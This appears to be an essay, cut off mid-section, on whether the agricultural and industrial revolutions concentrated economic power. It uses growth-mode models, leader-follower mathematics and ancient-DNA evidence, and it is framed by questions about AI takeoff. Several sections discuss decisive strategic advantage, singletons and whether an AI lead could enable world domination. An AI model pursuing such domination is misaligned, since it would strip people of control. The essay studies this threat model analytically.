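# Whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions concentrated or spread economic power

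## Growth modes and what it means to dominate one

Twice in the last twelve thousand years or so, the human economy began to grow much faster than it ever had before. The agricultural revolution started around 10,000 years ago, when people in a few places began farming instead of hunting and gathering. The industrial revolution started in Britain a little over two centuries ago. Each began with a small minority of the people then alive. Scholars disagree about whether that minority gained lasting dominance over everyone else or a head start that faded as others adopted the same methods. The question has recently also come to interest people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to set off another acceleration, and who want to know whether a single company or country could end up with nearly everything.

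Economists disagree about whether history contains distinct revolutions or one long acceleration. "Dominance" can also mean several different things, and one group may hold one kind while another group holds another.

### A few steady modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has contributed most to the case for distinct revolutions. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, he argued that the economy doubles in size at a roughly fixed interval for very long stretches and then, rarely and with little warning, switches to a much shorter interval. Each long stretch is a growth mode, the interval is its doubling time, and the switch is a transition.

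Hanson estimates that over about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from some 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans, doubling roughly every 250,000 years (0.0003% annual growth). Farming populations doubled about every 900 years (0.08%), and industrial output doubles about every 15 (4.7%). The industrial figure is on the high side. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, a doubling every 20 to 30 years. Even at that rate, industrial output doubles at least 30 times as fast as farming populations did. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, each less than a single doubling time under the previous mode.

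The method behind these figures dates from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson took a history of world output by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, substituted newer population estimates for the earliest periods, and tried to fit the resulting 54 data points with a sum of a few exponential curves. Such a sum produces modes almost automatically, because the fastest-growing curve is negligible for a long time and then, within a few of its own doublings, outweighs all the others combined. Four curves matched the data with an average error of 1.8%. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning, and Hanson thought it was there only because the industrial transition was too gradual for a simple sum to capture.

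So he gave the old and new modes a way to interact. If the old mode yields $x$ and the new one $y$, total output becomes

$$(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. With $a = 1$ this is the plain sum again. With $a$ above 1 the modes act as substitutes and the changeover is sharp; with $a$ between 0 and 1 they complement each other and the changeover drags on. Three modes now sufficed, with an average error of 1.7%.

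| Doubling time of each mode | 2008 article | Sum of four curves | Three modes, CES form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained | none | 58 years | none |
| Industry | about 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The best-fitting value of $a$ was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming techniques. This plausibly affects who gains, because people living by the old mode have more to offer newcomers who want to buy their grain than newcomers who only want their land. But $a$ is estimated from very few observations, so it would be rash to build much on this inference. It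 is also a little awkward that the two fits agree closely on hunting and farming, where the data are poorest, but differ on industry, where they are best. Industry becomes the largest term in 1903 in the plain sum and in 2020 in the CES version, which has the economy of the 1990s still partway through the change.

### Or one long acceleration

The rival reading explains growth without revolutions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two old ideas. The first is that more people produce more useful inventions, each of which any number of people can use at once. The second is that better techniques feed more people. Together, these imply that the percentage growth rate of population rises in proportion to population itself. This is hyperbolic growth, which accelerates so quickly that, taken literally, it reaches infinity on a finite date.

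Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a looser version, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found that size has a weaker effect on growth than in Kremer's model, but still a strong one. On the central estimate, an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times as fast. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, which Roodman treats as a sign that the human economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he observes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples" on a graph with suitably stretched axes.

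Hanson reported that the best hyperbola missed his data by 10% on average, against less than 2% for a sum of four exponentials. This does not settle the matter, because the sum has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has three, so the sum should fit better. A test that Roodman ran against his own model is more informative. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included earlier industrial growth. Three such results in a row are hard to attribute to luck, and Roodman takes them as a strong hint that the nineteenth century broke with the past. Kremer found no break at 1800 in his whole sample, but could find one after cutting the data off at 1960.

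The figures for the farming transition have a more basic problem, which is that they are partly guesswork. Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014) explains that DeLong built his output series by combining population estimates with an assumption that most people lived near subsistence. His population figures came from Kremer, who took most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Angus Maddison, who compiled the other standard series, drew heavily on the same atlas for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), so agreement between the two series is little evidence that either is right. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."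 Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph. He concluded that a one-off jump around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola does. DeLong still introduces such figures to his students, in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026), as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

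The evidence that growth accelerated within the farming era depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. The growth rate therefore roughly doubled, which is consistent with an accelerating curve but not with a steady farming mode. If the world had 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates become about 0.042% and 0.047%, and the acceleration nearly disappears. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends continuous acceleration, accepted in a reply to Garfinkel that errors of this size or larger are quite plausible. He added that discarding the ancient numbers hurts both sides, and that the period since 1500, the only one with decent data, looks much more like steady acceleration than a clean jump between exponentials.

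One piece of Kremer's evidence depends much less on ancient population estimates. At the end of the ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in order of land area, as we would expect if larger populations invent faster. The Old World held 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Four regions are a tiny sample (Kremer puts the probability of that order arising by chance at 1 in 24), and the pattern fits growth in jumps as well as smooth growth. But the smaller regions' failure to catch up in more than ten thousand years does suggest what happens without diffusion, the spread of techniques by copying, trade, teaching, migration or theft.

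If growth simply sped up along one curve, the move to farming has no beginning or end in the growth record, and it makes little sense to ask how the first society to make that move fared. Kremer's main equations also treat the world as a single pool of people and ideas, so they give the same total whether one region pulls ahead or all rise together. If growth instead came in distinct modes, a small part of the economy grew fast, and the world average climbed once that part outweighed the rest. Particular people lived in the fast-growing part, so we can compare how they fared with how others did. Christiano grants something like this pattern for farming, where the food people produce overtakes the food they find. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* allows for a mixture, with gradual acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

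Economic history can be treated as a mixture of growth modes even without accurate figures for world output, because foraging, farming and factory production are different ways of making a living, and archaeologists and historians can date when each arrived in a given place. The exact doubling times estimated for each mode are much less reliable.

### Dominance of what kind, and by whom

People who say that a transition concentrated economic power may mean that one actor's share of world output grew, or that its output per head did. A country can have high output per head but a small share of world output. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which hasn't invented very much but is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use what others invented. Its share of world output is tiny.

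Before about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so a society's share of world output was roughly its share of world population. A group could therefore take over most of the world's production while its members became worse off. This may have happened to the early farmers. When people gave up hunting and gathering for grain, DeLong writes, they "got shorter, sicker, and more unequal".

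Another form of dominance is control over other people, meaning the power to tax them, command them or take their land. It does not always come with wealth, since a rich trading city may rule nobody outside its walls and a poor army can conquer rich provinces. A lead in any of these respects may be brief. The society or firm that adopts a new mode first (the leader) keeps its position only if those that adopt it later (the followers) fail to reach the same level. The time followers take to reach that level is the lag, so a claim about lasting dominance must cover the length of the lag as well as the size of the lead.

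The answer also depends on whether we mean the power of a firm, a state, a region or everyone who uses the new mode. On Hanson's account, farming communities grew so fast that they soon held most of the world's population. Economic power was therefore extremely concentrated if we treat farmers as one group, but hardly concentrated if we treat each farming society separately. According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, part of Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed's book *Economic Prehistory*, most farming societies lived in villages of a few hundred people. Some villages governed themselves and others belonged to larger political units, but no single farming society ruled the rest. Hanson makes a similar distinction for industry in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), where he argues that the gains to first movers have shrunk with each transition. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe,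 he says, while Western Europe gained a good deal more on outsiders.

One view is that whoever moves first in a transition comes to dominate the world, because the leader outgrows everyone else until the rest are negligible or subject to it. A competing view is that new modes spread too widely for that, so the leader ends up as one user among many. The history of farming seems to support both views, depending on the unit of analysis. Wide spread can also be bad for people outside the new mode, because a mode can spread by displacement, when its users replace other people, as well as by diffusion, when they teach them.

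In writing on AI, the extreme case is called a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on the rivals of the day, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since it could require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

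In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced on one another. It could arise if somebody gained a decisive lead in a technology such as AI and used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

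An actor might have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it, and a singleton might form by agreement without any one actor being ahead. Neither term is defined by economic output. If a country made most of the world's goods but its rivals could still copy its techniques and defend their borders, it would have no decisive strategic advantage and would not be a singleton.

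## The mathematics of a lead: when it grows, holds or shrinks

The simplest argument for lasting dominance is that whoever grows fastest ends up with nearly everything. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints a November 2008 blog post in which Hanson tried to summarize the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought a single machine might improve itself fast enough to take over the world. In Hanson's summary, "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins", whatever its initial disadvantage. Yudkowsky replied that his thesis had a different format and depended on what happens when an AI uses its improvements to get better at improving. But Hanson's line is correct as mathematics, which leaves the questions of how long "eventually" is and what would have to stay true until then.

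Continuous growth rates simplify the algebra. At 1% a year they hardly differ from ordinary annual rates, but an economy growing continuously at 100% a year multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of 2. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.

### A leader that keeps growing faster

Suppose the leader starts with a share $s_0$ of world output and grows at rate $g$, while everyone else grows more slowly, at $g - d$. After $t$ years the leader's output is proportional to $s_0e^{gt}$ and everyone else's to $(1-s_0)e^{(g-d)t}$. Dividing the leader's output by the total, and cancelling $e^{gt}$ from top and bottom, gives the leader's share:

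$$s(t) = \frac{s_0}{s_0 + (1-s_0)e^{-dt}}$$

The leader's own growth rate matters only through the gap $d$, so a leader growing at 3% in a world growing at 2% gains share exactly as fast as one growing at 51% in a world growing at 50%.

A leader whose share of world output rises from 25% to 90% goes from producing a third as much as everyone else combined to producing nine times as much. This 27-fold change takes about $3.3/d$ years, because the natural logarithm of 27 is about 3.3.

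| Leader's starting share | Years to 90%, gap of 1 point | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 330 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 680 | 68 | 6.8 |
| One millionth | 1,600 | 160 | 16 |

The arithmetic supports Hanson's phrase about initial disadvantage. With the same growth advantage, an actor with a millionth of world output needs only about five times as long to reach a dominant share as an actor with a quarter of it. But the growth gap has to last the whole time. A country that began with 25% of world output and grew 1 point faster than everyone else for fifty years would have about 35%, a large gain but still far from all of it.

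Hanson's doubling times can be used to estimate how long a new growth mode takes to become dominant. If farmers were 1% of the world's people and doubled every 900 years, while hunters doubled every 250,000, farmers would reach 90% in nearly 9,000 years. An industrial sector that doubled every 15 years, in a world otherwise growing at the farming pace, would go from 1% of output to 90% in about 150 years. In both cases, the rise from 1% to 90% takes about ten doublings of the new mode.

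These are the combined shares of everyone who uses the new mode. If some hunters take up farming, the farming share rises faster than the formula predicts, but the first farmers' share of the world rises more slowly. The inventors themselves can take over only if something stops other people from adopting the faster method, or at least from using it as effectively.

### Equal growth with a head start

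Followers may instead adopt the new methods and grow as fast as the leader, but always some years behind. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, used this as the first of two models of how techniques spread. In this model, a firm or farm uses the best technology that was available a fixed number of years ago, and the lag is shorter where managers are better educated. Their main evidence was that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They thought less educated farmers were prudent to wait until they had seen a technique work for someone else.

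If the follower today is where the leader was one lag ago, the leader is ahead by however much it has grown since. For a steadily growing leader,

$$\frac{\text{leader's output}}{\text{follower's output}} = 2^{\text{lag}/\text{doubling time}}$$

If the leader and follower grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant. Its size depends heavily on the doubling time. With a 35-year doubling time, a 50-year lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2.7. If output doubles every year, a one-year lag gives a factor of 2. If it doubles every month, the same lag contains twelve doublings and gives a factor of 4,096.

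These ratios compare economies that would otherwise be the same size, but in practice the leader may be small. Suppose the leader has 5% of the world's people, everyone else is equally far behind, and the doublings apply to output per head.

| Lag, in doubling times | Leader's output per head, relative to followers' | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% |
| 3 | 8 times | 30% |
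| 5 | 32 times | 63% |
| 7 | 128 times | 87% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 98% |

A country in this position could be eight times as rich per head as the rest of the world and still produce less than a third of world output. It would produce more than half only if the lag exceeded about four doublings.

A short lead could matter a great deal when everyone is moving fast. Daniel Kokotajlo applied this idea to AI in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI brings something like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth what a 30-year lead used to be.

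The conversion is sound because the leader goes through the same number of doublings in either case. But if world output doubles every 20 to 30 years, a 30-year lead is only one to one and a half doublings, which would put the leader ahead of an otherwise identical rival by a factor of two or three. If Kokotajlo is right about the warships, military dominance takes a much smaller lead than economic dominance, and an actor could have a decisive strategic advantage while producing far less than half of the world's output.

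### Growth that feeds on itself

Doubling times may also shrink as an economy gets bigger, which is what happens under hyperbolic growth. Suppose that a country's growth rate equals its output $Y$ multiplied by a constant $k$, and that it neither trades with other countries nor copies them. Then $dY/dt = kY^2$. Dividing both sides by $Y^2$ and integrating shows that $1/Y$ falls by $k$ every year, so

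$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting output. Davidson applies this equation to countries after AI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If we set $k$ at 0.01 and start two countries at sizes 2 and 1, the larger one initially grows at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
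|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 20% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

The ratio takes 40 years to rise from 2 to 6, then grows without limit as year 50 approaches. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must stop applying before then. The leader ends up 3 times as large as the follower if growth levels off in year 25, and 51 times as large if it levels off in year 49.

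The follower stays 50 years behind the leader throughout. Its output reaches 2 in year 50 and 4 in year 75, each exactly 50 years after the leader's did. Both countries follow the same growth curve, and the ratio of their outputs rises so sharply only because the leader grows more and more over a 50-year lag. When growth rates change like this, the ratio depends on how many times the leader's output actually doubled during the lag, which can't be found by dividing the lag by today's doubling time.

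Kremer derived the same equation for the populations of regions with no contact, and tested it on the regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. He started them all at the same density, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the model's one free constant so that the Old World would reach its actual density in 1500. For 1500, the equation gives densities of 0.056 in the Americas, 0.034 in mainland Australia and 0.031 in Tasmania, which means almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania over 11,500 years.

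The prediction for Australia is not far from the estimated density, but the Americas had over six times as many people per square kilometre as the equation predicts. Kremer calls the assumptions behind this exercise heroic and lists several possible reasons for the discrepancy, including differences in land quality. The exercise doesn't support any particular estimate of how far small isolated populations fall behind large ones. Isolated societies can also lose technology, which the equation does not allow. Archaeological finds show that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability.

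The result depends on isolation. Kremer points out that if techniques can spread between countries, even after an arbitrarily long lag, a larger population no longer implies faster technological change, because a small country can use inventions from everywhere. The ratio between leader and follower can still grow, however. If the leader's growth is accelerating, a follower that receives every technique exactly 50 years late keeps falling further behind, and the ratio stops rising only if the lag shortens.

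In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of his 2019 argument because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year. The company is 3 years ahead. If the rival starts gaining 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the company only 0.3 years ahead, and it would need 300 to stay 3 years ahead.

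Kokotajlo pictures two projects that share nothing as identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one 3 seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time between them stays at 3 seconds, as in the hyperbolic example. If most of the acceleration comes instead from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public knowledge. In his example, 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from discoveries that anyone can use.

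If progress speeds up tenfold and a lead shrinks from 3 years to 0.3, the lead is still the same number of doubling times. So a general acceleration need not turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. For that to happen, the leader would have to produce much of the acceleration itself and keep it secret, or start with a lead that was already long.

### When copying gets easier with distance

Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with a fixed lag. They argued that people should adopt a new technique sooner when it is more profitable, and that followers gain more from copying when they are far behind. In their second model, a follower improves faster the further it is from the frontier. This is a model of catch-up growth, in which followers grow faster because others have already done the inventing.

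The mathematics is tidiest if we measure distance as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Call this log gap $x$. The leader grows at $g_L$. The follower grows at $g_F$ through its own efforts, plus $cx$ through copying, where $c$ is the speed of copying. The gap therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g_L - g_F - cx$$

When the gap is small, the follower has little to copy and the leader pulls away. When the gap is large, copying more than makes up for the leader's faster invention. The gap settles where the two balance:

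$$x^* = \frac{g_L - g_F}{c}$$

Suppose the leader grows at 2% a year, the follower would grow at 1% by itself, and $c$ is 2% a year. The log gap then settles at 0.5, which makes the leader about 1.65 times as productive, wherever the two began. Half of any difference from the settled gap disappears every 35 years.

If invention speeds up fivefold in both countries, the leader grows at 10% and the follower would grow at 5% without copying. If copying stays as slow as before, the log gap settles at 2.5 and the leader is about 12 times as productive. If copying also speeds up fivefold, the ratio stays at 1.65. Faster growth by the leader therefore widens the settled gap unless copying speeds up in the same proportion.

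A follower that invents nothing and only copies settles at a lag of $1/c$, here 50 years, no matter how fast the leader grows. This is the fixed lag again, with the same problem that 50 years can contain one doubling or hundreds.

How badly the follower does depends on how copying responds to its distance from the frontier, and economists have used more than one rule. Nelson and Phelps made the boost from copying proportional to the percentage by which the frontier exceeds the follower's level, not to its logarithm. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) added the follower's own growth to that rule and compared it with a logistic one, in which the boost can never exceed $c$. They suggest that a distant follower may struggle to use very advanced techniques, perhaps because those techniques suit a country with much more capital.

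For a follower at one tenth of the leader's level, with $c$ still at 2%, copying adds 18 percentage points of growth under the Nelson-Phelps rule, 4.6 under the logarithmic rule and 1.8 under the logistic rule. The leader-to-follower ratio that each rule eventually settles at differs even more.

| Leader's growth minus follower's own growth | Nelson-Phelps rule | Logarithmic rule | Logistic rule |
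|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 5 points | 3.5 | 12 | no limit |
| 25 points | 13.5 | about 270,000 | no limit |

The choice of rule scarcely matters when the leader's advantage in invention is 1 point. At 25 points it matters more than anything else, and under the logistic rule copying cannot stop the follower's share from shrinking towards zero. This happens whenever the advantage exceeds $c$, because the follower then grows permanently more slowly than the leader.

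Benhabib and Spiegel tested the rules on the total factor productivity (output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital) of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. The logistic rule fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. The threshold was estimated from the same data, which makes this result weaker evidence, and they say it is not a formal test. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the required level, which had risen slightly to 1.95 years. So even under the rule least favourable to followers, most countries seem to have had enough schooling by the end of the century to gain on the leader in productivity.

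We can't tell from this which rule would hold if the leader grew at 10% or 50% a year, because the United States never did. It is also hard to know whether copying would speed up along with invention. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because AI research had, since people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb, but grants that new technology might make secrets easier to steal. If AI can do research quickly, it can presumably also help a follower work out what the leader did, though we don't know how much.

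### Joining at different dates

So far every follower has been copying from the start, but in the industrial era many countries didn't begin to grow quickly until long after Britain did. In *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000), the economist Robert Lucas simplified an earlier model by Robert Tamura to simulate countries that join industrial growth at different dates, with technology spreading from those already growing. In the simulation, inequality between countries first rises, because a few are growing and the rest are not, and then falls as latecomers join and catch up. Lucas reported that the results fit the observed course of average growth and relative incomes well, and he used the model to forecast both for the following century.

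A simplified example, with numbers that are not Lucas's, shows the pattern. Four countries start with equal populations and equal incomes. One begins growing at 2% a year. The others' incomes stay flat until they start growing after 50, 100 and 150 years. Each then grows at 2% a year plus a boost from copying, given by the logarithmic rule with $c$ at 2%.

| Year | Leader's share of total output | Richest country's income, relative to poorest |
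|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 |
| 50 | 48% | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 51% | 7.4 times |
| 150 | 42% | 20 times |
| 200 | 33% | 3 times |
| 250 | 28% | 1.5 times |

The leader's share peaks after 100 years, but the gap between richest and poorest keeps widening for another 50 as the last country to join falls further behind. During those 50 years, industry appears to be spreading economic power if measured by the leader's share (first column) but concentrating it if measured by the gap (second column). When the last country joins, it grows at 8% a year, four times as fast as the leader ever did, because it has so much to copy.

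The decline depends on everyone joining eventually. If the last country never joined, its income relative to the leader's would fall toward zero, though the leader's share of the total would still end up near a third. The decline also depends on the leader not stopping the others from joining while its lead is largest, for example by conquering them. The equations don't rule this out, because they apply only to followers that remain free to join.

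Doublings are a better unit than years for comparing the two transitions. On Hanson's figures, a people 900 years late to farming was one doubling behind, as was a country 15 years late to industry (or 20 to 30 years, at Davidson's slower pace). If the first farmers had room to keep multiplying, a people who took up farming 3,000 years after them would have faced neighbours about ten times as numerous. At a doubling time of 25 years, a country that began industrial growth a century after an otherwise equal rival would have faced a rival 16 times its size. These are only illustrations, and both assume that the follower could not speed up by copying. For both transitions, then, we need historical evidence of how many times the leaders' output doubled before the followers reached the same level.

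## Archaeology, ancient DNA and long-run comparisons: who gained from farming

Farming spread slowly, so the first farmers had a very long head start. Olsson and Paik (2020), in *A Western Reversal Since the Neolithic?*, averaged archaeological dates within modern borders and found that people in what is now Syria began farming about 9,700 years ago, and people in Denmark about 5,600 years ago. At Hanson's doubling time of 900 years, a population in Syria could have doubled four or five times before people in Denmark began farming. To turn that lead into lasting dominance, the early farmers had to fill the land before other people invented farming or learned it from them, and then keep that land.

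### Several inventions of farming

Farming began separately in many parts of the world. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov identified eight centres in 1926, according to *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture* (2022). He looked for regions where a crop had many varieties, its wild ancestors still grew and people had cultivated it for a long time. Greger Larson and colleagues (2014), in *Current Perspectives and the Future of Domestication Studies*, counted at least 11. The number depends partly on where we draw the boundaries. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* (2021) gives eight, but lists the Middle East and the Fertile Crescent separately, though they overlap. The other six are China, Mesoamerica, the Andes, Near Oceania (New Guinea and nearby islands), sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America.

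The Near East was probably the first region to domesticate crops. *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication* (2014) dates the start of wheat, barley, lentil and pea domestication there to nearly 11,000 years ago. The oldest domesticated squash in the American tropics is about 10,000 years old, and maize followed in Mexico about 9,000 years ago. Millets in northern China were evolving to suit cultivated ground by 6,500 years ago, and rice in central China around 6,000 years ago, according to *Unravelling domestication* (2025). At face value, these dates give the Near East a lead of 1,000 to 5,000 years, or between one and six doublings. The real gaps could be smaller, because the Chinese dates mark changes in the plants themselves, and people may have tended those plants long before they changed.

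For most of that time, Near Eastern farmers' lead was useless outside western Eurasia and north Africa. They could not reach Mexico, for example, and by the time Europeans crossed the Atlantic in large numbers, Mexicans had been growing maize for more than 8,000 years.

Even within the Near East, the first farmers came from several distinct populations. In *Genomic Insights into the Origin of Farming in the Ancient Near East*, Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues (2016) analysed DNA from 44 ancient people and found that the first farmers of the southern Levant were genetically very different from those of the Zagros mountains in Iran, and that each group descended from local foragers. Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion for central Anatolia, in modern Turkey, in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*. The crops have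 mixed origins too. In *Barley domestication*, Allaby (2015) traces barley to wild populations spread across the Levant and beyond, whereas many people had assumed that each crop came from one place and one culture.

Where farming began, the people already living there seem to have become the first farmers. This was also true in East Asia, where Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*, found no need to assume an outside founding population. The pattern was often different in places that farming reached later.

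### Learning or replacement

When archaeologists find wheat and sheep bones above layers that contain only wild food, either farmers moved in or the locals learned to farm, and both would leave the same remains. Olsson and Paik used dates from 765 sites, which show that farming spread from the Near East at a fairly steady speed. Migrating farmers could have spread it this way, as many archaeologists had already inferred, but so could people copying their neighbours, one valley at a time.

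DNA from skeletons can often settle whether local foragers learned to farm or farmers moved in. Geneticists read a person's genome at about a million positions where people vary, then look for the mixture of older populations that best reproduces the result. The first farmers at a site should resemble the foragers who lived there before them if the locals learned to farm, or the people of the region the crops came from if farmers moved in. Some parts of the genome also show whether men or women moved. Mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA and fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, so a community of local men and immigrant women would have local Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA from elsewhere.

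In most of Europe, incoming farmers largely replaced the foragers. Between about 6500 and 4000 BC, descendants of farmers from western Anatolia spread across the continent and mixed with local foragers. In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (2026), Olalde, Altena and colleagues estimate that the newcomers contributed 70% to 100% of the ancestry of later farmers, depending on the region.

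A figure like that could arise without farmers killing foragers. If farmers start as 10% of a region's people and their numbers grow half a percentage point a year faster than the foragers', they will make up 90% after about 880 years, even if nobody dies by violence. At Hanson's average rate for the farming era, 0.08% a year, the same change would take about 5,500 years, more than twice as long as farming took to spread across Europe. So farmers moving into new land must have multiplied much faster than average, arrived in large numbers, or reduced the number of foragers, but we can't tell which from ancestry percentages.

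The wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, in today's Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, are an exception. Olalde and colleagues assembled genomes from 112 people who lived there between 8500 and 1700 BC. Farmers had settled the fertile soils just to the south by about 5500 BC, but people along the rivers and coast kept hunting, gathering and fishing, and added some farming. Their ancestry stayed about half forager until roughly 2500 BC, some 3,000 years after forager ancestry had collapsed in most of Europe.

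The earliest of these part-time farmers, from about 4400 to 3800 BC, varied in ancestry. One mother and daughter had only forager ancestry, while several other people had more than half their ancestry from farmers. All 43 men with usable Y-chromosome data had lineages common among earlier foragers, but 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues infer that forager communities took in farmer women, who plausibly brought knowledge of farming with them. It is hard to know whether the women came willingly, because a marriage alliance and a raid would leave the same genetic evidence.

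Geography probably protected these people. The first farmers' methods suited the fertile soils to the south much better than dunes and peat bogs, and wild food was plentiful. Neighbouring farmers had little interest in the foragers' land, so the foragers had time to adopt what was useful. The case shows that foragers could take up farming and survive as a population when they had land to do it on, but few foragers in Europe were so well protected by geography.

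The spread of farming through much of Africa is a second case of replacement. Farmers who spoke Bantu languages moved from the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon to southern Africa over several thousand years. Pontus Skoglund and colleagues (2017), in *Reconstructing Prehistoric African Population Structure*, analysed genomes from 16 prehistoric Africans and concluded that the farmers completely replaced local foragers in some regions. Malawi is the clearest example. The foragers who lived there between about 8,100 and 2,500 years ago got about two thirds of their ancestry from a lineage related to the San of southern Africa. They seem to have left almost no descendants among the people of Malawi today. In other parts of southern Africa, the farmers and foragers mixed.

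In Europe and Africa, farming gave its users an overwhelming advantage as a group. But as far as anyone knows, no farming people directed either expansion. Small communities moved a short distance, had children and moved again, and their distant cousins at the other end of the continent had no obligations to them. DNA is also a poor guide to power in general. A king who taxed a province for centuries but sent few settlers might leave no trace in its people's genomes.

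### Replacement of the first farmers

Europe's first farmers later suffered much the same fate as the foragers. From about 3000 BC, people descended from the Yamnaya, who herded animals on the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian seas, spread into northern and central Europe. Wolfgang Haak and colleagues (2015) studied 69 ancient Europeans in *Massive Migration from the Steppe Was a Source for Indo-European Languages in Europe*. They estimated that people in Germany who used Corded Ware, pottery decorated by pressing cord into wet clay, traced about three quarters of their ancestry to the Yamnaya. According to *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (2021), every population sampled in these areas had substantial steppe ancestry by the end of the Neolithic, although the amount varied considerably.

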